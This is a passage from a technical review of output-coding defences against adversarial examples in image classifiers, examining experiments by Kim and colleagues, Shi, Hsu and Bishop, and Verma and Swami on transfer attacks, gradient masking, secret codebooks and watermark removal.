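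These figures fit the claim that coded networks have less similar gradients, but they fit the proposed cause less well. If the agreement began at the output and partly survived backpropagation, it should weaken on the way to the pixels. For the one-hot pair it gets stronger, from 0.24 at the second convolutional layer to 0.35 at the input. This increase would be expected if the networks had learned similar patterns in the pixels, but it isn't decisive, because averaging over channels may have hidden some agreement in the middle layers.

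The low correlation between coded networks may also depend on the loss. Kim and colleagues correlated gradients of the loss, and coded networks are trained with squared error. Two such networks could have unrelated leftover errors and still be vulnerable to the same changes to the input. Gradients of the margin loss would give a fairer comparison.

The correlations don't predict transfer very precisely either. Images made on coded A caused errors on 16.4% of digits in one-hot C, and images made on one-hot C caused errors on 3.9% in coded C. The reported correlation is 0.01 in both cases.

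### The length of the code

Kim and colleagues chose the length of 2,000 after trying nine lengths on MNIST, again with one step and ε = 0.2.

| Length | Black-box accuracy | White-box accuracy | Unaltered digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45.4 | 18.1 | 96.8 |
| 20 | 52.4 | 23.5 | 97.0 |
| 40 | 62.4 | 27.4 | 97.9 |
| 80 | 71.3 | 38.8 | 98.3 |
| 200 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 98.5 |
| 500 | 78.0 | 39.5 | 98.8 |
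| 1,000 | 79.6 | 45.8 | 98.8 |
| 2,000 | 83.6 | 54.9 | 99.1 |
| 3,000 | 82.9 | 45.3 | 98.9 |

Most of the black-box improvement occurs by length 80. White-box accuracy rises by 9 points between lengths 1,000 and 2,000, then falls by almost 10 at 3,000. The peak at 2,000 has no obvious cause, so chance differences between training runs may be large. Picking the length with the best result also makes later results at that length look slightly better than they should.

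The caption doesn't name the substitute for the black-box column. The white-box figure at length 2,000, 54.9%, is the one for coded A. If coded A were also the target in the black-box column, the figure there should be 88.7%, 92.5% or 82.9%, depending on the substitute. The table instead has 83.6%, which is the accuracy of one-hot C on images made on coded A. This may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the column shows that longer codes make a network a worse substitute, and doesn't measure how well it resists attacks made on other networks.

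*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) suggests another explanation for the trend. It reports that networks with more output dimensions resist direct attacks better, and that an attacker who must fool many tasks at once can't succeed on every one. But the gains slow down when the outputs are correlated. Extra tasks are a poor model for extra code entries because, in a ten-class code, the class determines all 2,000 target values, so an attacker only has to change the class rather than succeed separately on each value.

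### Changing the code and the loss separately

In an ablation, Kim and colleagues trained two partial versions of their method to find out which parts matter. The first kept one-hot labels but used squared error. The second used orthogonal codewords of length 10 with softmax and cross-entropy. The table also includes the ordinary one-hot results from the main experiment where they exist. All the substitutes are ordinary one-hot networks.

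| Target's code and loss | A attacked from A | A attacked from C | C attacked from A | C attacked from C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-hot, cross-entropy | – | 56.8 | 30.1 | – |
| One-hot, squared error | 43.4 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 58.8 |
| Orthogonal, length 10, cross-entropy | 48.7 | 67.4 | 53.7 | 62.6 |
| Orthogonal, length 2,000, squared error | 88.7 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 96.1 |

Neither change does much by itself. When A is attacked from A, accuracy is 43.4% with only the loss changed, 48.7% with only the code changed, and 88.7% with the full method. This column has no ordinary baseline because Kim and colleagues report one-hot A against its own white-box attack but not against attacks from a second one-hot A. Relative to the baselines in the two middle columns, squared error alone changes accuracy by −1 and +12 points, the short code alone by +11 and +24, and the full method by +36 and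 +64.

One pair of results fits poorly with the idea that gradient correlation drives transfer. Ordinary one-hot A and C have an input-gradient correlation of 0.25, and A is 56.8% accurate on images made on C. With squared error, the correlation falls to 0.09, but A's accuracy barely changes, at 55.9%.

The version with the short code doesn't test the code alone, because it also scales the output vector to length 1 before comparing it with the codewords. Ten perpendicular codewords in ten dimensions are a rotation of the one-hot code, so by the rotation argument the gain must come from the scaling or from chance. The scaling matters because it limits the network's confidence. If the codewords also had length 1, softmax could never give any class a probability above about 0.24, so even a perfect output would still produce a substantial loss.

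The full method differs from one-hot labels with squared error in the number of outputs and in the scale and directions of the codewords. Kim and colleagues changed all three together, going from 10 outputs to 2,000 and from codewords of norm 1 to codewords with β = 1,000, so the largest improvement in the table can't be attributed to any one change. It may require a combination, such as squared error with a very large scale.

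### CIFAR-10 with adversarial training

The effect is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where Kim and colleagues combined the code with adversarial training. Their baseline was the adversarially trained one-hot network released by Mądry and colleagues. The transfer attacks used 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The two substitutes were an independently trained copy of the baseline and a coded network with the same codebook as the coded target.

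| Attack | One-hot baseline | Coded network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.3 | 89.4 |
| From the one-hot substitute | 62.5 | 65.2 |
| From the coded substitute | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| White-box, 1,000 steps | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| White-box, 5,000 steps, 50 restarts | 44.9 | 52.4 |
| Query-based, without gradients | 46.6 | 56.9 |

Knowing the code doesn't help the attacker here. The coded target is 72.2% accurate on adversarial examples made with the substitute that shares its codebook and 65.2% accurate on those made with the one-hot substitute, so the one-hot substitute gives the stronger attack. On MNIST, without adversarial training, the coded substitutes gave stronger attacks against coded targets.

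A slight matching effect remains. The coded substitute does 1.6 points better against the coded target than against the baseline, while the one-hot substitute does 2.7 points better against the baseline. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is about half a point for each substitute-target pair, and differences between training runs could add more.

The coded network's 2.7-point accuracy lead over the baseline under attack from the one-hot substitute is hardly evidence of lower transfer, because the coded network was already 2.1 points more accurate on unaltered photographs. The attack lowered the baseline's accuracy by 24.8 points and the coded network's by 24.2. The two networks may also differ in more than their output code, since the baseline is a downloaded model and Kim and colleagues trained the coded network on a mixture of clean and altered images. A one-hot network trained on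 the same mixture would have been a better baseline.

The results for adversarially trained MNIST networks, with ε = 0.3, are similar. The baseline was 94.9% accurate against the one-hot substitute and 95.0% against the coded one, while the coded network was 96.9% and 96.8% accurate. The substitute's code made practically no difference here. The coded network was also more accurate on unaltered digits (99.2% versus 98.4%). On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the coded networks again did better against one-hot substitutes. On CIFAR-100 they were also 7 points more accurate without an attack, so that comparison is also hard to interpret.

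### How far the attack goes past the boundary

Kim and colleagues tuned the attack on CIFAR-10 by varying its confidence κ and measuring the coded target's accuracy. The confidence caps their margin loss, which sets how far past the decision boundary the attack pushes the output. Without this tuning, the coded substitute would have looked much weaker.

| Confidence κ | 10 | 300 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
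| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target accuracy (%) | 83.0 | 80.9 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 72.2 |

At κ = 10, the attack costs the target 6.4 points of its ordinary accuracy. At κ = 1,500, it costs 17.2 points.

The scale of the code probably explains why the numbers settle there. If these networks used the MNIST settings, β = 1,000 and length 2,000, the squared distance between two codewords is 2 × 1,000², or 1,000 when averaged over the 2,000 entries. An output on a wrong codeword then has a margin of 1,000. With κ = 10, the attack stops 1% of the way from the decision boundary to that codeword, so a target with a slightly different boundary may still classify the image correctly. With κ = 1,500, the output would have to go past the wrong codeword before the attack stopped, which will rarely happen, so raising κ further has no effect.

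### Signs of gradient masking

On CIFAR-10, the coded network has a larger lead against direct attacks than against transferred ones, with 7.5 points against the white-box attack with restarts and 10.3 points against the query-based attack. Neither attack uses a separate substitute, so differences between substitute and target can't explain these leads. Either the code makes the network more robust in some other way, or it makes the attacks less effective.

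Kim and colleagues checked for gradient masking in several ways. Multi-step attacks beat single-step ones, white-box attacks beat transfer attacks, and gradient-free attacks did no better than gradient-based ones on CIFAR-10. They also raised the pixel limit, and an attack with no limit reduced accuracy to 0%. These checks are sensible, and many defences with broken gradients would fail at least one.

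The intermediate results are less reassuring. In the table below, the figure for a limit of 8/255 comes from the 1,000-step attack above.

| Pixel limit (out of 255) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box accuracy (%) | 78.9 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 53.1 | 53.0 | 50.4 | 48.1 | 29.7 | 27 |

Any change within 8/255 is also within 10/255, so the true accuracy at 10/255 can't be above the 52.4% that the restarts reached at 8/255. The attack at 10/255 left 53.0%, so it failed on some inputs that can be misclassified within that limit. Accuracy also falls in an odd pattern, by 12 points between limits of 2/255 and 4/255, by less than 8 between 6/255 and 14/255, and by 18 between 14/255 and 18/255. A network could behave like this, but an attack that often gets stuck at medium limits would produce the same plateau. Results for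 the baseline at these limits would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

Kim and colleagues attribute the white-box gain to a less linear network. They plotted three test images along the gradient direction and saw straight lines for the baseline but curves for the coded network when it classified the image correctly. However, they plotted the value of the true class's output neuron for the baseline and the squared error for the coded network. Squared error follows a curve even if the network is perfectly linear. If the output moves away from its codeword by 1, 2 and 3 units, the squared error is 1, 4 and 9. To compare the networks' linearity, they would have to plot the coded network's score for the right codeword, c · z.

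On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of ordinary damage, such as noise, blur and fog, the coded network averaged 83.4% accuracy and the baseline 81.5%. The gap is about the same on undamaged images, so this result doesn't suggest that the coded network is especially robust to such damage.

### Removing a watermark

Kim and colleagues also used the code to hide a stolen model. In the watermarking scheme they attacked, a model's owner adds a mark to some training images and trains the model to give these images particular wrong labels. If a suspect model gives the same wrong labels, the owner has evidence of theft. Kim and colleagues treat the marked images as adversarial examples that should transfer from the original model to the stolen copy.

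They fine-tuned a stolen CIFAR-10 model on half of the test set, with a new output layer, and tested it on the other half.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Watermark detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen model, unchanged | 84.7 | 98.6 |
| Fine-tuned with one-hot labels | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| Fine-tuned with the random orthogonal code | 80.2 | 12.9 |
| New one-hot model, trained from scratch | 48.3 | 6.1 |
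| New coded model, trained from scratch | 48.0 | 10.0 |

The drop from 87.8% to 12.9% shows that retraining with the code can stop specific wrong answers from carrying over. The coded model also kept most of the benefit of the stolen weights.

This experiment is weak evidence about transfer attacks. The owner plants the watermark during training, whereas an attacker finds an adversarial example by following a gradient through an existing model. The two fine-tuned models also differ in more than their labels. The coded model is described as having frozen convolutional weights, a much wider last layer and no softmax, while the only change described for the one-hot model is a reinitialised last layer. Training with squared error may have been enough to keep the new layer from responding to the watermark. The coded model was also 5.4 points less accurate than the one-hot model, so it probably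 lost some useful features along with the watermark.

If the convolutional weights stayed frozen, the coded model computed the same convolutional features as the stolen one, so its response to the watermark must have changed in the later layers. The MNIST experiments instead trained two networks from scratch until they had dissimilar gradients.

### A control with two codebooks

Kim and colleagues did not test transfer between two coded networks with different random codebooks. When they attacked a coded network from a coded substitute, both networks used the same code. All their other transfer attacks on coded networks used one-hot substitutes, which differ from the target in loss, length and scale as well as codewords. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a different codebook.

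The missing experiment is fairly simple:

1. Draw two random orthogonal codebooks with the same length and scale, and add a padded one-hot codebook that matches them in both.
2. Train several networks with each codebook, using squared error and different starting weights.
3. Attack every network with the margin loss, without a low cap on confidence, and check that the attack works well on its own substitute.
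4. Compare transfer between networks with the same codebook to transfer between networks with different ones.

On MNIST, adversarial images made on coded C left coded A 82.9% accurate when the two networks shared a codebook. If an equally strong substitute with a new codebook also left coded A about 83% accurate, the difference in codewords would have no effect, and the low transfer would have to come from the loss, length or scale. If accuracy rose to, say, 95%, the codewords themselves would matter, and the rotation argument would be incomplete as an account of how these networks train. Testing the padded one-hot networks would show separately whether random codewords are needed.

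Repeated training runs are important here. The jumps in the code-length table suggest that one pair of networks could easily give a misleading answer.

### Tests on larger networks

No published study appears to have repeated the random orthogonal experiments on larger models or run the control with two codebooks. The closest independent evidence comes from Saito and Roy's DenseNet experiments, which used random codewords with entries between −1 and 1. These codewords are nearly perpendicular, with typical cosines of about 0.09.

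Saito and Roy made adversarial examples on the ordinary one-hot version and tested them on the two versions trained with squared error. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The first two attacks search for the smallest change that fools the substitute, and the third uses momentum and has a very tight pixel limit of 0.01.

| Attack on the substitute | One-hot, squared error | Random codewords, squared error |
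| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48.3 | 61.2 |
| DeepFool | 45.1 | 61.7 |
| Momentum, ε = 0.01 | 89.5 | 92.6 |

The network with random codewords did better than the one-hot network by 3 to 17 points. It also did better on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, by 1 to 10 points, but was level or slightly behind on MNIST. These results are some evidence that random codewords help beyond the switch to squared error. However, the networks also differ in their output functions. The one-hot network uses softmax, while the coded network uses tanh, which squashes each output separately into the range from −1 to 1. The targets also don't include a second cross-entropy network, so the experiment doesn't show how well the examples would have transferred between two such networks.

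Saito and Roy also ran the standard Carlini–Wagner attack with full access to the coded CIFAR-10 network. The network's accuracy was 58.3%, only 3 points lower than under the transferred version. When they replaced the standard objective with their distance-based margin loss, the success rate of targeted attacks rose from 36.8% to 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6% to 71.5% on MNIST. Ordinary one-hot networks still did worse, since both attacks succeeded against them every time.

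Chen and colleagues used larger networks too, including VGG19 and ResNet-110, and repeated their attacks with three random seeds. They tested only direct attacks, so their results don't show whether unusual labels reduce transfer. Pang and colleagues included a momentum transfer attack, but they placed the class centres as far apart as possible and applied them to the features, so they didn't test random orthogonal codes.

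Later work has moved towards codes fitted to the data. In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen (2025) learn the codebook with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones. They report better robustness than two baselines on four datasets. A learned codebook can change how far apart the classes are and which ones are neighbours, so a robustness gain from one wouldn't show whether randomly rotated codewords reduce transfer.

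## Codes kept secret from the attacker

An unusual output code might protect a target because it differs from the substitute's code, or because the attacker can't find out what it is. Kim and colleagues' experiments test the first explanation. Their attacker used either a one-hot substitute or one with the target's own codebook, and never had to guess the target's code.

An attacker who knows the target's code can train a substitute with the same code. Keeping the code secret prevents this, but it helps only if networks with different codes have different weaknesses. A secret random orthogonal codebook probably fails this condition, since the rotation argument implies that an attacker could draw their own codebook and attack just as effectively. The control with two codebooks, which Kim and colleagues did not run, would test this.

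### Hidden splits of the classes

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, proposed a secret code that changes the learning task itself. The developer builds M binary classifiers:

1. For each classifier, flip a coin for every class to put it on side 1 or side 0.
2. Relabel the training images accordingly and train an ordinary two-way network on them.
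3. Write down each class's M coin flips. This string is its codeword.
4. To classify an image, run all M networks and find the codeword nearest to their answers in Hamming distance. If it is fewer than Mr places away, name that class. Otherwise, abstain.

The scheme is Dietterich and Bakiri's, with random codewords and the option to abstain. The threshold r is below 1/3. The user sees only a class name or an abstention, never the individual bits. An attack succeeds only if the ensemble outputs a wrong class.

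Here is an example with four classes, ten classifiers and r = 0.2.

| Class | Codeword |
| --- | --- |
| Cat | 1011001010 |
| Dog | 0110011101 |
| Truck | 0010110011 |
| Frog | 1001110110 |

The first classifier separates cats and frogs from dogs and trucks, and the third separates frogs from everything else. The codewords for cat and frog differ in five places. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat and flips the third, fifth and sixth answers. The string is now 1001111010, which is three places from the cat codeword and two from the frog codeword. Frog is nearest, but the ensemble abstains because two is not below Mr = 2. To get "frog", the attacker has to flip one of the two remaining answers that differ between the codewords.

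### Why a split is different from a rotation

An orthogonal codebook keeps all the classes distinct, so the last layer can account for a rotation while the earlier layers stay the same. A split discards the distinctions within each group, and no last layer can recover ten classes from a single bit. The first classifier in the example doesn't need to tell cats from frogs. It can use any pattern that separates the two groups, and a change that makes an ordinary network classify a cat as a dog may not affect that pattern.

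It is less clear how much this alters what real networks learn. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) analyses a simplified network trained on coarse labels. After training, the network detects the features of individual subclasses about k times more weakly than the features the subclasses share, where k is the number of subclasses. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with two coarse labels and found that the classes under each label merged in the network's features.

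In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) got a different result. They paired the CIFAR-10 classes without regard to meaning, such as cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 with the five pairs as labels. The features within each pair still formed two clusters. A linear classifier recovered the ten original classes from these clusters with 93% accuracy, about as good as ordinary training. The clusters also appeared in DenseNet, but not in VGG.

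The choice of groups may explain part of the disagreement. Cats and ships have little in common, so a network that has to give them the same label must learn to recognise each. On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues found that bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed under the official label "vehicles 1", while randomly grouped classes separated much better. The splits in the secret code are also random, so these networks may well still learn the individual classes.

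### The assumption and the theorem

Like most proofs in cryptography, the security proof starts from an assumption about a simpler problem. Take an image x of class y and a wrong class t. Draw a random split that puts y and t on different sides, and let f be the classifier trained on it. The attacker must choose a change δ without any access to f. Let d be the attacker's failure rate, the probability over random splits that f gives the same answer for x + δ as for x. Shi, Hsu and Bishop assume that, for every allowed δ and every c > 0,

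d ≥ 1/Nᶜ

once the number of classes N is large enough. In words, no single change fools nearly all the splits that separate y from t. The assumption puts no limit on the attacker's computing power, because it covers every allowed change and not just those that are easy to find. It also doesn't say how many classes are enough, so for a ten-class dataset one has to estimate d directly.

The theorem says that an attack on the whole ensemble would also work on a single random classifier. If an attacker can fool the ensemble with probability s, the same change has a failure rate on one classifier of

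d < 2(r + √(ln(1/s) / 2M)).

If r is small and M is large, this forces d to be close to zero, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem also allows Q queries if the attacker fixes them all before seeing any answers. The conclusion then holds with probability at least 1 − 4NQ √(M(1 − r)/(2πr)) · 0.945ᴹ.

The main step of the proof counts bits. The attacker can make the ensemble answer t only if the ensemble's output string matches the codeword of t in all but a few places.

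1. The codewords of y and t agree in about half the places. There the attacker needs no change.
2. In the other places the attacker has to flip the answer, which works with probability 1 − d.
3. A given bit therefore matches t with probability at most ½ + ½(1 − d) = 1 − d/2, so on average at least Md/2 bits are wrong.
4. The ensemble names t only if fewer than Mr bits are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent coin flips strays from its average, limits the probability of this to exp(−2M(d/2 − r)²) when d is above 2r.

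With M = 200, d = 0.5 and r = 0.1, about 50 bits are wrong on average and the ensemble tolerates fewer than 20. The bound is exp(−400 × 0.15²) = exp(−9), or about 0.0001. It weakens quickly as d falls:

| Failure rate d | Average wrong bits | Bound for one wrong class | Bound for nine wrong classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.37 | none |
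| 0.2 | 20 | none | none |

Adding classifiers helps only when d is greater than 2r. With M = 2,000, the bound for d = 0.3 drops to 0.00005, but for d = 0.2 there is still no guarantee.

The last column is included because an untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class. The chance of producing at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances, which multiplies the bound by N − 1 if d is the same for every class. Shi, Hsu and Bishop include this factor in their proof but omit it from the final formula, which should have ln((N − 1)/s) in place of ln(1/s). For ten classes, M = 200, r = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the correction raises the limit on d only from 0.41 to 0.46. The limit applies to the wrong class that the attack reaches most often, so the ensemble's strength depends on its weakest pair of classes.

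### What queries reveal

The part of the proof about queries has a more serious gap. It needs to show that the answers almost never depend on any single classifier, so that they reveal nothing about its split. An answer depends on a particular classifier only if the other M − 1 leave the vote exactly at the abstention threshold. The proof bounds the probability of this by treating the output string as random and counting the strings that lie at the threshold distance from some codeword.

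Training puts the output string for a cat picture near the codeword for cats, so the string is not random relative to the codewords. If the two were unrelated, the chance of a 200-bit string falling within 20 bits of any of the ten codewords would be below 10⁻³⁰, and the ensemble would abstain on practically every photograph. An attacker can also choose queries near the threshold for abstaining. If each bit has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether the ensemble answers or abstains depends on the last of the 200 classifiers about 9% of the time.

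This gap doesn't affect an attacker who sends no queries. That attacker chooses the change without knowing anything about the splits, so the bits are independent and the bound, including the factor for the wrong classes, holds.

The theorem covers only queries that the attacker fixes in advance. Papernot and colleagues train their substitute in several rounds, using earlier answers to choose later queries. Attacks that need only labels adapt even more closely. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), those without a substitute typically begin at a point on the target's decision boundary and use each answer to move closer to the original picture. They don't need the codebook, though against this ensemble they would have to get past the region where it abstains. They also need many queries, and the same paper notes that poor starting directions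 are hard to refine with fewer than 100. The method in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) needed fewer queries than 13 earlier methods, but the paper still calls the number of queries a major obstacle in practice.

### Frogs

To test the assumption, Shi, Hsu and Bishop trained 30 random binary classifiers on each of two datasets. They used an ordinary ten-class network to alter every test image towards each wrong class, and counted how often the binary classifiers that separate that class from the true one changed their output.

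On MNIST, with one gradient-sign step and ε = 0.3, the highest success rate for any pair of original and target digits was 14%, for images of 1 altered towards 7. On CIFAR-10, Shi, Hsu and Bishop used projected gradient descent with a limit of 8/255 and a wide residual network as the substitute. Most pairs again satisfied the assumption, except when the target class was frog. Success rates for that target were particularly high if the original picture showed another animal. They write that the assumption fails when pictures of cats, deer and dogs are altered towards frogs.

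Suppose, for illustration, that d is 0.1 for cats altered towards frogs. With M = 200, about ten bits will be wrong on average if the change disturbs no other bits. The ensemble tolerates up to 19 wrong bits at r = 0.1, so it will nearly always answer "frog". The developer could lower r, but then the ensemble would abstain on more ordinary pictures.

Frogs may stand out because the networks learn to detect them under almost any split. If a split groups frogs with ships and trucks, no common pattern covers all three, so the network has to recognise frogs separately. An attack that adds the frog pattern will then push the answer to the frogs' side, even if the attacker doesn't know which side that is. Shi, Hsu and Bishop suggest that easily confused classes also look alike to people, but resemblance alone doesn't explain why frogs stand out, since a cat looks more like a dog than like a frog.

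Other experiments show that ordinary networks readily classify images as frogs when they contain none. When Goodfellow and colleagues took one gradient step from random noise towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class, the network assigned the image to that class every time for frog and truck, but only 24.7% of the time for airplane. But frog doesn't seem to be a default label for unrecognisable images. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), four other CIFAR-10 networks labelled 100 noise images as cats or birds, never as frogs. The attack therefore probably adds something that networks associate with frogs.

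If so, the frog result is good evidence for the shared-feature account of Ilyas and colleagues. The frog examples transfer even though the binary networks have two outputs instead of ten and no label that means "frog", so transfer does not require identical class labels.

The low success rates for the other pairs are harder to interpret. They may mean that random splits lead to different features, but targeted attacks often transfer poorly between ordinary networks too. The experiment lacks a control for this, which would be a second ten-class network attacked with the same images. With only about 15 relevant classifiers per pair, the estimates for single images are also rough. Even if an attack fooled all 15, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%.

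### A weak attacker

The MNIST results also depend on a weak attack. Shi, Hsu and Bishop repeated the test with ε = 1 to show how robust their assumption is, but that limit lets an attacker replace a picture of a one with a real seven. A low success rate at this limit would only show that a single gradient step is a poor way to exploit such a large allowed change.

They tested the complete ensemble with a standard benchmark attack, which trains a small two-layer substitute over several rounds of queries and then takes one gradient-sign step. The ensemble did well at low thresholds but lost some accuracy on ordinary images. The score counts an abstention as correct on an attacked image and wrong on an ordinary one, so an ensemble that always abstained would have perfect accuracy under attack. They could have used a much stronger substitute, as they already had when testing the individual classifiers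 on CIFAR-10.

An attacker could also train networks on random splits of the classes. With ten classes, there are only 2⁹ − 1 = 511 ways to divide them into two non-empty groups. The attacker can train a network for each split, or just for the 256 that separate the original class from the target class, and look for one change that fools as many networks as possible. This would directly search for the change that the assumption rules out. It takes a lot of computation but is feasible, as Nasr and colleagues used 512 substitutes with different keys against their file-type detector. With 1,000 classes, the attacker could not train a network for every split, but a random sample might be enough to find a change that works on most splits.

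Adversarial training might strengthen the binary classifiers, but it could also make their weaknesses more alike, which the splits are meant to prevent. *Defense That Attacks* found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer unusually well, perhaps because these networks rely on patterns that other networks also use. If adversarial training pushed every binary classifier towards the same patterns, a change large enough to fool one might fool most of the others. Each classifier would also need its own adversarial training, multiplying the computation by the number of classifiers. Nobody appears to have tested adversarial training with these splits.

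### Secret keys in other defences

The idea of a public method with a secret key comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs's principle. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) applied it to classifiers, assuming an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data and can observe the outputs, but lacks the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that a secret is legitimate only if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

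Hidden splits do poorly on the first condition, because each new code requires training M new networks. They also depend on keeping the weights private, because anyone who has the networks can run a few labelled cat images through each of them and read off the codeword for cats. The same method works for a random orthogonal code, where the average output for a class is close to its codeword.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues had already tried secret random binary codes on MNIST in *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018). They used one network with many outputs and rejected any image whose output bits did not exactly match a codeword. Attacks made on an ordinary network fooled that network 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the attack. The coded network rejected or correctly classified 94% to 99% of all the altered images, including those that had not fooled the ordinary network.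 Its accuracy on unaltered digits was 98.6%, compared with 99.3% for the ordinary network.

These attacks were made on a one-hot network, so they tested the effect of using a different encoding from the attacker's, not the effect of keeping the code secret. Zhao and colleagues also argue that the coded network has learned a different mapping. On 10,000 images of random pixels, three ordinary networks each agreed with a fourth on between 3,763 and 5,748 images, while the coded network agreed with it on none. But the coded network couldn't have agreed on any image if it rejected them all, and the exact-match rule could make it do so even if the networks had learned very similar features.

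Some developers use keys to make deployed models differ from each other. *Sitatapatra* (2019) embeds a key inside the network's layers. An attacker who can query one copy can still find adversarial examples that fool it, but those examples shouldn't work on copies with other keys. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) also gives every model its own key, so that a compromised model doesn't endanger the rest. For this purpose, the models only need to differ from each other, as long as the attacker can't query the other copies.

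The clearest tests of secrecy use keys that scramble the input. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) applies a keyed transformation to each image before classification. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) broke the version that shuffles pixels within blocks, without knowing the key. Their attacker has the classifier's weights and training data, freezes the weights, and trains a new first stage to replace the secret transformation, stopping when the combined network classifies ordinary images well. This bypass network has usable gradients, and adversarial examples made with it reduced the target's accuracy from 97% to 0%.

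Rusu and colleagues then tested their own keyed defence, which fits a small neural network to each image and passes that network's internal activations to the classifier. The secret key fixes the small network's starting weights and the order of its training. The table shows the target's CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attacks from each source, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

| Source of the attack | Accuracy under attack |
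| --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 81.9% |
| Ten networks with the same defence and other keys | 75.6% |
| One adversarially trained network | 39.2% |
| All 23 substitutes | 37.0% |
| Bypass network | 35.3% |

Copying the defence with the wrong keys helped the attacker only a little, so the keys seem to make networks differ. But a single adversarially trained substitute with no key did far more damage, nearly as much as the bypass attack. Keeping the keys secret therefore didn't hide the weaknesses that this substitute could find. Shi, Hsu and Bishop did not report a test with an adversarially trained substitute. Judging by the table, it should be one of the first attacks to try on hidden splits.

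*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) concedes that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier keyed defence, and proposes several secret input and output layers instead of one. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) considers an attacker who knows everything about a detector except a secret bit string. The attacker treats the string as random and models it with a mixture of coin-flip distributions. The same approach would suit hidden splits, since an attacker can draw random splits and train on them. No published study appears to have attacked hidden splits this way.

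## Error-correcting codes against attackers who adapt

Shi, Hsu and Bishop's codewords have to stay secret. A developer could instead publish the codewords and rely on the distance between them, as Verma and Swami (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*. Like Dietterich and Bakiri, they draw an analogy with a noisy channel, but in theirs the noise is the attacker's change, which they concede isn't random.

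### Why distance between codewords should help

Their design changes the decoder, the codewords and the number of networks.

The decoder computes the same kind of class score that Philippon and Gagné later used, from squashed outputs and codeword entries. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides by the sum over all classes to get probabilities:

pₖ = max(σ(z) · cₖ, 0) / Σᵢ max(σ(z) · cᵢ, 0),

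where z is the network's output, σ the squashing function and cₖ the codeword of class k. The aim is to leave room for uncertainty. Take two classes with one-hot codewords, a σ that maps to the range from 0 to 1, and logits of 4 and −4. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.9997, and the new decoder gives it 0.98. If an attacker raises the second logit to 8, softmax gives the wrong class 0.98, but the new decoder gives it only 0.504. To get a confident error, the attacker would also have to lower the first logit.

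The classifier still picks the wrong class, though. The squashing function always increases with its input, so with one-hot codewords the largest logit gets the highest probability under either decoder. The new decoder therefore changes only the classifier's confidence.

The codewords come from Hadamard matrices. Any two 32-bit codewords differ in 16 places, which is enough to correct seven wrong bits. Verma and Swami argue that the attacker must therefore move the output further than with one-hot encoding, which takes a larger change to the image. This follows only if the same change to an image moves the outputs of coded and one-hot networks by similar amounts, which they report is the case on several datasets.

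A NeurIPS reviewer questioned this step in comments the conference published in 2019, writing that the submitted paper's code was equivalent to a repetition code and that the larger last layer would seem to cancel the code's benefit. If a one-hot network copies each of its outputs eight times, for example, its codewords differ in 16 places instead of two. But an attack that flips one output flips all eight copies, so the network is as easy to fool as before.

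Hadamard codewords can contain this kind of repetition. Verma and Swami use the first ten rows of the Hadamard table as their codewords. If the table follows Sylvester's construction and keeps its original row order, each of the first 16 rows of the 32-bit table is a row of the 16-bit table written twice. The longer code therefore doubles the distance between codewords but doesn't divide the classes in any new way.

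Extra bits therefore help only if they fail separately. For this reason, Verma and Swami divide a Hadamard code equally among four networks that share no weights. Bits from the same network can still fail together, however. In the 32-bit version, each network produces eight bits, so a network that gets all of them wrong makes one more error than the code is guaranteed to correct.

The table gives their white-box results with projected gradient descent, as percentage accuracy. The pixel limit is 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

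| Classifier | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-hot, softmax | 86.4 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| One-hot, new decoder | 86.5 | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| One-hot, new decoder, two networks | 87.7 | 10.0 | 38.2 |
| 16-bit code, one network | 86.6 | 9.9 | 42.1 |
| 16-bit code, four networks | 88.8 | 51.5 | 92.9 |
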